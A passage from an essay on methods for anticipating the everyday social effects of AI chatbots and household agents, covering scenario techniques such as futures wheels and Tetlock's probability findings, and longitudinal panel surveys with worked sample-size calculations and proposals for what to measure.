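Glenn admits that the wheel is no better than the judgement of the people drawing it. They may mistake correlations for causes, and the wheel does not show clearly how likely each change is or when it would come. Peter Wagschal, whom Glenn cites, kept out wild guesses by accepting only entries that everyone in the group found plausible. That rule could also exclude everyday effects. In 1939, a group of engineers might have rejected a mother's suggestion that television would mind the children.

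One of Glenn's own example wheels leads from ever smaller and cheaper communication devices to a faster, more complex daily life, and then to information overload. That describes the smartphone years fairly well, but the wheel doesn't estimate how large any of these effects would be. Another wheel describes a future video recorder that tracks what its owner watches and recommends programmes. Streaming services now do this, but Glenn was listing product features, and the wheel doesn't extend to how long people would stay up watching.

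### Putting numbers on the arrows

Martin Jones, of the American research organisation MITRE, tried to add the missing numbers. His *Generating Social Impact Scenarios* (1972) sets out a seven-step procedure. The analyst defines the task, describes the technology, states assumptions about society, picks the areas of life to examine, and makes a preliminary analysis of the effects. The analyst then lists what governments or others could do about those effects, and repeats the analysis with those actions included.

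One of Jones's simpler chains begins with man-made fabrics. Americans buy less cotton, Black farm workers in the South lose jobs and move to northern cities, welfare costs rise, white residents leave for the suburbs, and the cities elect Black officials. The chain resembles Ogburn's from the tin can to the birth rate and has the same weakness, since fabrics explain only part of the migration. Farmers were also buying mechanical cotton pickers, which Ogburn's committee had singled out in 1937. Jones wanted future scenarios to include other causes.

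In his most detailed scenario, Jones traced what would follow if the American government raised the compulsory retirement age for its employees from 70 to 75. Each arrow from cause to effect has four labels: a probability, a direction, a magnitude (strong, moderate or weak) and a delay. For example, (0.9, +, M, 1–12) means a 90 percent chance of a moderate increase within a year. The consequences include fewer people moving to Florida and pressure to lower the step up into a bus. Jones pointed out that other analysts could dispute a single arrow without rejecting the whole scenario, which is hard to do with a vague story.

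However, the magnitude label gives too little information about a diffuse effect. An analyst would label one fewer call to a relative each week "weak" whether it happened in a thousand households or 100 million. Jones partly saw the problem, since he wanted later versions to show how widely each effect would spread.

He also thought that a realistic scenario might need 50 or 100 arrows instead of his 11, some running in both directions. He thought analysts should write alternative versions for different probabilities, magnitudes and delays. Even if each of his 11 arrows had only one alternative, there would be 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible scenarios. Analysts would have to choose a few, and their choices could bring back the assumptions the method was supposed to expose.

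### Letting people's standards change

Later reviewers found the 1977 survey by the WRR, a Dutch council, hard to score, but the council's own problem was that people mostly used it as a forecast, perhaps because well-known experts had contributed to it. *Government and Future Research* (1989), in which the council looks back on its own work, explains that neither of the survey's two versions was meant as a prediction. One assumed that the economy would keep growing by 3 percent a year, which is close to what futurists call a surprise-free projection.

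In 1980 the council therefore published a deliberately provocative scenario in which the government put economic growth and markets first. Most reactions were hostile, though the scenario closely resembled the 1977 growth version, which had caused little argument. The council reasoned that people argue more readily about goals than about apparent facts. In 1983 it worked out several futures based on different political values. It came to judge such work by how useful it was for decisions rather than how accurate it was.

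That is a reasonable aim for a government adviser, but it makes failure hard to recognise. The council said the 1983 report had little influence because politicians had already settled on restoring the economy and did not want to consider alternatives. It also doubted that an accurate forecast would have helped earlier. In the late 1960s the Dutch thought 80,000 unemployed was a lot, and by 1989 there were 665,000. Few people would have believed a forecast of that number.

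By the mid-1980s the objections to the 1980 scenario had almost disappeared because opinion had moved towards it. Most scenarios leave no room for such a shift. In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (2010), Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding argue that methods for anticipating a technology's effects concentrate on "hard" impacts on health, safety and the environment, and neglect "soft" impacts on roles, responsibilities and identities. Even methods that cover soft impacts, they argue, tend to treat morality as fixed while the technology changes. According to a project description from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, ordinary scenarios also usually rely on technologists' views and leave out disputes.

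Their alternative is the techno-moral scenario, in which the writer starts with current moral views, imagines the arguments a technology would provoke, and judges how people might plausibly settle them. *Exploring techno-moral change* (2009) suggests drawing on arguments that recur whenever a new technology arrives. In the agent example, people currently take a birthday message as a sign that the sender remembered. One day a woman learns that her brother's agent has written his messages for years. She calls it cheating, and he answers that people have always bought printed cards. Families might come to treat such messages like printed cards and expect a phone call from anyone who really cares. Or they might stop forgiving anyone who forgets a birthday, since an agent never forgets one.

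Shifts in social attitudes can change how far a technology spreads. Many people found meeting a partner online embarrassing in the 1990s, and a forecaster who assumed they always would could not have expected it to become so common.

The stock arguments help a writer imagine the dispute over a technology, but not predict its outcome. A writer who lets people's standards change without limit can also explain away any harm by assuming that people will get used to it. It is safer to describe the change using measures that mean the same before and after it, such as how many minutes a brother and sister talk each month, and to consider separately how they feel about it.

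### Who writes the story

In *Future User-Product Arrangements*, Dorrestijn, Van der Voort and Verbeek (2014) propose a cycle that begins and ends with one person using one product. Designers first examine how the product guides, persuades or forces its user. They then imagine larger, longer-term changes, and finally return to the product to decide what to alter. Their example is employees who use their own phones and laptops for work. These employees may come to mix work and leisure, and in an extreme future every worker becomes a freelancer. For a household agent, the designer might notice that it offers to answer Grandma's message but never suggests calling her, imagine the effects of ten years of this, and then add a "call her" button.

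Dorrestijn and colleagues advise looking at what a product makes people do, whatever its designers intended. This addresses the mistake that planners made with texting and the Minitel. They also mention that some people who stopped walking because they own a car have taken up jogging, a reaction that a simple chain of effects would leave out. Their paper is theoretical and does not test whether designers who follow the cycle foresee more.

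For *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), 106 Americans wrote short stories about personal chatbots, choosing whether the effects were good or bad. Fifty-one of the stories took place in private everyday life. Forty-seven described benefits to individuals and 40 described harms to them, but only 5 described benefits to society, while 26 described harms to it. Several writers expected people to talk to one another less, and one expected isolation to lower the birth rate. These ordinary users gave daily life far more attention than the expert panels had.

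These counts show what came to mind, not how large any effect will be. Kieslich and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how common and severe the harms would be.

The 2023 study on AI and the news suggests that different groups notice different harms. Among 119 European writers, only the news consumers mentioned mental harm or growing tired of the media, and only the technology developers mentioned hacking. The consumers were the smallest of the three groups, so group size doesn't explain why only they mentioned those harms. But each group was told to write about a main character from its own group, which may account for much of the difference.

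Diffuse effects are also hard to convey in a story. Kieslich's team asked for a plot with events that lead to some impact, and a character going to bed ten minutes later provides little plot. Writers have good reason to give the character a breakdown or a lost job instead. The story may then resemble an incident report, with one victim and one cause. A writer could avoid this by describing the same ordinary evening in 2026 and in 2036 and leaving readers to find the differences.

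AI models can now produce such stories in bulk. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used a model to write stories about harm from AI in the news, so that people could judge what a proposed law would change. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) extends the approach by having the model rewrite a story as if a rule were in force, such as one requiring publishers to help readers identify AI-written articles. This takes little effort, but the results show what readers think a law would do, not its actual effects. Stories written with AI ideas also resembled one another in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which is a drawback when looking for effects nobody has thought of.

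### What happens to the probabilities

*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, summarises Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which he tested a scenario exercise on some of the experts. One question was whether Canada would break up. When Tetlock asked it plainly, the experts' probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then split the future into many branches, combining election results, referendums, economic downturns and levels of bad feeling, and asked for a probability for each. The total now averaged 1.58, and it reached 2.09 among "foxes", the experts who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory.

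The same thing could easily happen with agents. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that agents will reduce phone calls between relatives by 2035, and a 70 percent chance that they won't. A scenario exercise then asks about three separate ways it could happen:

- agents send messages instead: 0.2
- relatives have nothing left to arrange: 0.2
- older people talk to their own agents for company: 0.15

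These add up to 0.55, and with the 0.7 for no fall, the total is 1.25. Scaling everything back so that it adds up to 1 gives

0.55 ÷ 1.25 = 0.44

The forecaster has gone from 30 to 44 percent without learning anything new, just by picturing the routes one at a time.

Foxes normally forecast better than "hedgehogs", the experts with one big theory. After the scenario exercise, the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level, even when their probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1. Econlib (2006) adds that people raised their probabilities for things that did not happen, and that foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors. This is a serious problem for Jones's method, which requires a probability on every arrow. It is less relevant to the futures wheel, because Tetlock tested probabilities, not whether the exercise helped anyone notice a consequence they had overlooked.

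Scenarios did better in a later experiment. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to about 45 minutes of scenario training, the same amount of probability training, or no training. They scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2, with 0.5 for always answering 50-50 to a yes-or-no question. Scenario training produced more accurate forecasts than no training, but probability training produced the most accurate ones. Among people working alone, the average score in the middle weeks of a question was 0.40 with scenario training or no training, and 0.36 with probability training.

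The results may differ from Tetlock's because of what the training taught. It warned people against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 1, the error Tetlock had found. But the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date, stayed open for about 102 days on average, so the results don't show whether scenarios help anyone foresee how a device will affect family life over twenty years.

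No study seems to have directly tested whether scenario work catches what forecasts miss. A researcher could randomly assign 100 groups either to draw a futures wheel about household agents or to write a list, then seal the results for ten years. Judges who didn't know which groups had used the wheel could then count how many of the measured effects each group had named, and how many of its other entries had not happened. Checking the old scenarios would be a quicker but weaker test. Jones's paper includes a chain of consequences for two-way cable television in big cities that would be worth checking, though a single chain couldn't settle much.

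### From a story to something to watch

Until someone runs such a test, the case for scenarios rests mostly on how they work. They seem most useful for finding effects that nobody has listed. They may also help when forecasters expect an effect in the wrong direction, because a wheel can include both directions. One that Glenn reprints, about an American intelligence agency's software, lists both "more control" and "less control", which he considers a strength. Such a wheel would have kept Arnheim from being confidently wrong about citizens and public affairs, but he still would not have known which way turnout would go. Scenarios do little to help when forecasts leave out how large an effect will be.

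Scenarios can also help with effects that people foresee but then fail to watch, if the writers say what to measure. *Monitoring the future* (Botterhuis, Van der Duin and colleagues, 2010) describes an early-warning system for the Dutch Ministry of Justice that uses scenarios this way. Officials can look for signs of the changes in a scenario.

For the family with an agent, the signs could be answers to plain survey questions:

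- How many phone calls did you have with relatives outside your home in the past seven days?
- Of the last five messages you sent to a friend, how many did you write yourself?
- Who arranged your child's last visit to a friend's house?

Repeated surveys can measure the size of the change, which the scenario did not estimate. Suppose people average 3 calls a week, with a standard deviation of 3, and the average falls to 2.8. Each survey would need about 3,500 people to have a good chance of detecting the fall. The surveys would also have to record who has an AI agent, since calls may be falling anyway as people switch to messages. They should start before most families have an agent.

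Scenario writers should also choose signs that the happier story is coming true. If agents free parents from planning, for example, parents may see their friends more, and the American time-use diary already records time with friends. It also helps to decide in advance what result would count as a warning, because once the data are in, almost any number can seem to fit the story.

Such a survey would still miss effects the scenario writers hadn't imagined. An open question at the end about what has changed at home since the agent arrived might reveal some of them, and would take each person a minute or two to answer.

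## Can panels catch what forecasts miss?

Questions about phone calls and children's visits only help if researchers start asking them early enough and keep asking the same people. They call these people a panel, but they also use the word for a group of experts who make forecasts. The experts on Baran's panel guessed which services people would want at home. Members of a panel survey only report what they did last week, then answer again some months later.

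### Sociologists as question-writers

The forecasting tournaments give little reason to expect sociologists to predict social change better than a straight line through past data, but sociologists may still be better than engineers at deciding what to ask. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked American chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt their creativity, their happiness and "your relationships with other people". To answer, users have to compare their lives with the lives they would have had without chatbots. This is Gilfillan's subtraction, and hardly anyone can do it reliably in their head. A woman who used to phone her mother three times a week and now phones twice may sincerely answer that chatbots neither help nor hurt her relationships.

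A sociologist could instead ask a panel member how many relatives she phoned in the past week and whom she last asked for advice. She would only have to remember, and the researchers would calculate the change. Sociologists also know how earlier surveys worded their questions, and repeating a question word for word lets them use the old answers as a baseline. Even a question about AI use needs care, because people who read the AI summary above their search results may not think of that as using AI. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, advises countries to test whether respondents understand their AI questions.

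### Seven interviews in Erie County

The sociologist Stuart Rice questioned the same Dartmouth College students more than once during the 1924 presidential campaign. But in *Panel Studies*, the sociologist Bernard Levenson credits Paul Lazarsfeld and Marjorie Fiske with the first systematic account of the panel method, in 1938. By then Lazarsfeld was directing the Office of Radio Research, which the Rockefeller Foundation had funded in 1937 to study what radio meant to different groups of listeners.

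Lazarsfeld lacked the money to follow people over time. In *Radio and the Printed Page* (1940), he wrote that his detailed case studies should have used people from his larger surveys, but he could rarely afford to do this. The foundation then gave him a new grant to study radio and print in the 1940 presidential campaign. Life magazine and the pollster Elmo Roper also contributed, according to Out of the Question's *Classic Media Studies from the 1930s and '40s*.

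He and his colleagues chose Erie County, Ohio. The archive entry for their data, Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet's *Erie County Study, 1940* (2006), describes four groups of about 600 voters each. Interviewers questioned one group every month from May to November and went back to each of the other three only once. By comparing the first group with the others, they could check whether repeated interviews were changing people's answers.

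Lazarsfeld's team expected the media to sway many votes. They found that radio and print had relatively minor direct effects, according to the encyclopedia entry *Lazarsfeld, Paul F. (1901-1976)*. So a panel can also show that people have exaggerated an effect. The study measured how seven months of campaign coverage affected voters. But most American homes already had a radio by 1940, so it came too late to measure how radio had changed people's evenings.

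### Why it helps to ask the same people

Lazarsfeld's group ran another panel in Elmira, New York, in 1948. Levenson reproduces the answers of 760 people whom interviewers asked about their voting plans in August and again in October. Adding up his figures gives four groups:

| Between August and October | People |
|---|---|
| Kept the same answer | 622 |
| Went from a party to undecided | 81 |
| Went from undecided to a party | 34 |
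| Switched from one party to the other | 23 |

Two polls of different people would have given only each month's totals, in which the undecided rise by about 6 percentage points. The panel shows that 138 people, or 18 percent, changed their answer, and that most of those changes cancelled out. Similarly, the national average for loneliness could stay flat even if chatbots were comforting isolated widowers and drawing teenagers away from their friends.

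A panel also separates change within a person from differences between people. Suppose Ann usually scores 6.0 on a loneliness scale and Ben usually scores 3.0. Ann starts using a chatbot and Ben doesn't. A year later she scores 6.2 and he scores 3.1.

single survey: 6.2 − 3.1 = 3.1

panel: (6.2 − 6.0) − (3.1 − 3.0) = 0.1

The single survey would make chatbot users look much lonelier, but nearly all of the gap existed before Ann had a chatbot. The panel removes that earlier gap because her usual level of loneliness is part of both her scores. Surveying a new sample every year can't do this, however large the sample, because Ann would be surveyed in 2026 but not again in 2027.

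Panel results can still be misleading if something else happened to Ann that year, such as a divorce that made her lonelier and also led her to the chatbot. Two surveys before she starts using it are much better than one because they show whether she was already becoming lonelier. Researchers also have to keep surveying people for long enough, since Anderson and Stoneman found the small loss of social time only after two years of internet use.

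### How many people a panel needs

The number depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For an effect of 0.05 SD, the usual formula for one survey of two equal groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 6,300

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people.

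When researchers compare changes between two surveys, the number also depends on how closely people's answers in the two surveys agree. With a correlation of *r*, the variance of the changes is 2 × (1 − *r*) times the variance of the scores. If *r* is 0.7, which would mean that people who are lonelier than most this year are usually lonelier than most next year, the multiplier is 0.6:

6,300 × 0.6 ≈ 3,800 per group

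If *r* is 0.5, the panel needs as many people as the single survey, and below that it needs more. Answers ten years apart usually agree less than answers one year apart, so the saving shrinks as a panel ages. The smaller sample is a secondary benefit, because even in a single survey of 60,000 people, Ann's usual loneliness would still look like an effect of the chatbot.

### Dropouts and practised respondents

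Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them, or 37 percent, answered again about a year later. At that rate, a panel would have to start with more than 10,000 people in each group to end with 3,800.

The people who leave may also differ from those who stay. If the loneliest users stop answering, the panel will seem to have become happier. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically. They found that people who stayed heavily engaged with chatbots had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. But they measured engagement, time with others and final well-being in the same follow-up survey, so any of the three could have come first. Everyone was already using Character.AI at the start, so the study has no record of their lives before it.

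Researchers can reduce dropout by paying people to stay. The *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, the last of six questionnaires on AI from Germany's Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, offers a $10 bonus to anyone who completed all six.

Answering the questions may also change people. Someone who reports every year that she hasn't phoned her brother may eventually phone him. Some respondents become semi-professional. *Lonely Individuals Show Distinct Patterns of Social Media Engagement* (2025) studied German gig workers who often took surveys, and excluded those who took the most. Lazarsfeld's remedy of questioning some people only once or twice and comparing them with long-term respondents still works.

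### When nearly everyone has adopted

Panels that start late run out of people to compare. The Center for Social Informatics (2026) at the University of Ljubljana found that 80 percent of Slovenian internet users used generative AI in May 2026, up from 51 percent in 2025. If nobody stopped, 29 percent started during that year and 20 percent still didn't use it. To detect 0.05 SD between those two groups, with the same correlation as before, a panel would need:

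panel size = 1,900 × (1 ÷ share who start + 1 ÷ share still without)

The rows for the early and late years below use invented shares.

| Share using AI, start to end of year | Started that year | Still without | Panel size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 20% | 50% | 13,300 |
| 51% to 80% | 29% | 20% | 16,000 |
| 80% to 90% | 10% | 10% | 38,000 |

These numbers are after dropout. The people who still don't use AI are also becoming less like everybody else. DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, found that 59 percent of adults had used generative AI in the past three months, but only 8 percent of those aged 85 or over had. We can't learn much about chatbots by comparing a 30-year-old programmer with an 88-year-old widow, even if we compare changes in loneliness instead of levels, because loneliness changes for different reasons at those ages.

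Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, addressed the shortage of non-users by paying 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants. A randomly chosen half stopped for two weeks, and the rest stopped for one day as a comparison group. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. The researchers surveyed everyone before, during and after, so the study combined an experiment with a short panel survey.

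Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that gave up ChatGPT for two weeks, and its members reported seeing more people in person. They worked about as many hours as the others, and their general well-being didn't measurably change. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. About 8 percent of the two-week group wrote that they had turned to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, which message counts can't show.

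The participants knew what they had given up, though, and may have made an effort to see people. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 SD, but about a quarter of the two-week group and a third of the one-day group had stopped answering by then, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The earlier trials of giving people a chatbot to talk to found almost no effect. Both results could be right, since adding a few minutes of conversation a day is a smaller change than losing every assistant at once. A longer and larger trial would be worth funding.

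### What the existing surveys ask

Britain's best instrument for catching these effects is Understanding Society, a household panel run by the University of Essex. Interviewers return every year to the people in the original households and to their children (Understanding Society, 2026). The panel's published list of topics includes computer and internet use but doesn't mention AI, although a broader topic could include an AI question. To save time, the survey asks many questions only in some years. The fourteenth round, for example, covered loneliness but not device use, which the survey had last asked about a year earlier (Understanding Society, *Wave 14*).

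The ninth round added questions on loneliness for adults and on smartphone use for young people (UK Data Service, 2019). The smartphone questions came about ten years too late to show how teenagers lived before smartphones. But the loneliness questions were in place several years before ChatGPT, so research on AI today could use the answers as a baseline, even though nobody designed the questions for that purpose.

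The Netherlands is further ahead. The LISS panel asks its members about health, leisure, family and other subjects every year, and researchers can pay to add their own questionnaires (Centerdata, *LISS panel*). A survey specifically about AI and other automated systems started on the panel in 2024. *AlgoSoc Longitudinal Effects panel* (De León, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a first wave of 3,921 people and plans for six waves. In May 2024 the University of Amsterdam (2024) reported that 70 percent of Dutch people did not yet use generative AI.

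At that rate, about 2,700 of the 3,921 were still without it. If half of them have started since and all still answer the surveys, the panel could detect a difference of about 0.08 SD, roughly the effect Braghieri and colleagues found for Facebook on American campuses.

The AlgoSoc questions concentrate on public values in health, justice and the media, not on how people spend evenings at home. A later questionnaire went to members who had completed the third wave, and 82 percent responded. Krahmer's *AI chatbots for health related questions* lists its questions, which cover whether people have used a chatbot, what they see as its benefits and risks, and whether they would tell it their worries, but not whether they now ask a doctor or relative less often. Still, LISS lets researchers link one person's answers across questionnaires, so they could compare a member's chatbot use in 2025 with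 the same member's answers about leisure from years before.

| Survey | Do the same people return? | What it asks about AI | What it asks about daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding Society | Yes, yearly | No AI topic on its 2026 list | Leisure, loneliness and social support, some only in certain years |
| LISS | Yes, yearly | Separate questionnaires, such as the one on health | Leisure, family and health |
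| AlgoSoc | Yes, six planned waves | Use and opinions | Little, but researchers can add LISS answers |
| American Trends Panel | Yes | Frequency, companionship, emotional support, perceived help or harm | Depends on the survey |
| American Time Use Survey | No | No separate entry for chatbots | One whole day, with place and company |
| Eurostat | Mostly not | Use in the past three months and its purpose | Mainly online activities |

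Pew's American Trends Panel is a true panel, but Pew mostly uses it to report what share of Americans think or do something at a given moment. In February, Pew asked chatbot users whether they turn to chatbots for companionship or emotional support. If Pew asked the same members these questions every year, along with one about time spent with friends, it would have a useful record of change.

The American Time Use Survey has long recorded who people spend time with, but it surveys each person only once, about a single day, so it can't show whether the people who took up chatbots account for the fall in time with friends. The European Union statistics listed in Eurostat's *Individuals* (2026) separate private use of generative AI from use for work and education, but don't cover what the private use replaced.

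Small academic panels have better questions but fewer participants, and some questions appear in only one wave. The three-wave study *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) measured loneliness in the first and last waves but social connectedness only in the last, so it can show whether people became lonelier but not whether they became less connected.

Panel results can also take years to arrive. Understanding Society's data up to 2024 came out in April 2026. SOEP's *AI*, a catalogue entry for Germany's largest household panel, lists a 2026 test of what people associate with AI, with the data due in 2029.

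### Company logs and staggered releases

AI companies already have a much larger and faster record than any survey, because their logs hold every message with its exact time. Logs also don't depend on people's memories, and the two can disagree. In Zhao's trial, some people gave up AI for two weeks. Two weeks after the trial, they reported using it much less than the comparison group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not clearly differ between the groups. The records left out other chatbots and came from only half of the participants, but the mismatch is a reason to collect both logs and self-reports.

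However, logs begin when a person signs up, so they contain no baseline. They can't show the phone calls that users didn't make, or anything about people who never joined. The company also chooses what to publish. It would be better for members of an independent panel to let the company share their usage records with the researchers. The study of lonely Germans did something similar without a company's help, linking six months of participants' web-browsing records to surveys. It found that loneliness was associated with social media use but not with screen time in general.

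When a technology is released in stages, the people still waiting for it form a comparison group, which logs lack. The television freeze and Facebook's spread across colleges both created such groups. ChatGPT didn't, because it opened to most of the world on the same day. But companies often introduce new features in stages, and they could choose the order at random. They should randomize a household agent by town rather than by customer, since a family's agent also affects the neighbours the family no longer calls.

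People in one town resemble one another, so this takes a larger sample. If a survey covers 100 people in each town, and 1 percent of the variation in their answers is between towns, researchers have to multiply the sample by:

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.01 ≈ 2

That would mean about 7,600 people per group, in 76 early towns and 76 late ones. Companies may resist delaying the launch in half of the towns, though a few months would be enough to measure effects on phone calls and bedtimes. Measuring slower effects, such as those on friendships, would require continuing the panel after every town has the agent, when the late towns no longer provide a clean comparison.

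### What to measure first, and who could pay

It is too late to collect a fresh baseline for chatbots from most adults in rich countries, but researchers can still collect one from children too young to have used a chatbot, and they can still collect one for household agents. For agents, they should record the habits an agent could plausibly change, such as bedtimes, calls to relatives, evenings with friends and whom people ask for help. They should do this at least twice before most families have an agent, and later ask each family when they got one.

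The cheapest way to track everyday cultural effects is to add a few questions to existing panels. A new panel of 16,000 people answering a short online questionnaire twice a year would cost $640,000 a year, at an illustrative $20 per completed questionnaire, before recruitment and analysis. A national research council could afford it. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council already sponsors the Understanding Society panel, along with several government departments, including those for transport, education and health. UKRI's *138m investment in social science data infrastructure* announced enough public money to follow Understanding Society's 25,000 households for another ten years.

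AI companies could help fund the panel through a levy, but they shouldn't choose the questions or decide when to publish. A university or a non-profit institute, such as the one that runs LISS, would be better suited to run it. The panel would also need outsiders who know which habits are changing. For its twelfth round, Understanding Society reviewed whether it adequately captured how technology affects people's lives, and appointed experts to improve its questions (UKRI's *Understanding Society* describes the plan).

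A panel can only measure what somebody thought to ask. It would have measured the late hours in the 1933 radio list, but not the decline of friends as matchmakers, which apparently nobody had listed. Space in a questionnaire is also limited, so every question about AI takes the place of another. Questions about habits are safer, because "What time did you go to sleep last night?" will still make sense when people have forgotten the names of today's chatbots.
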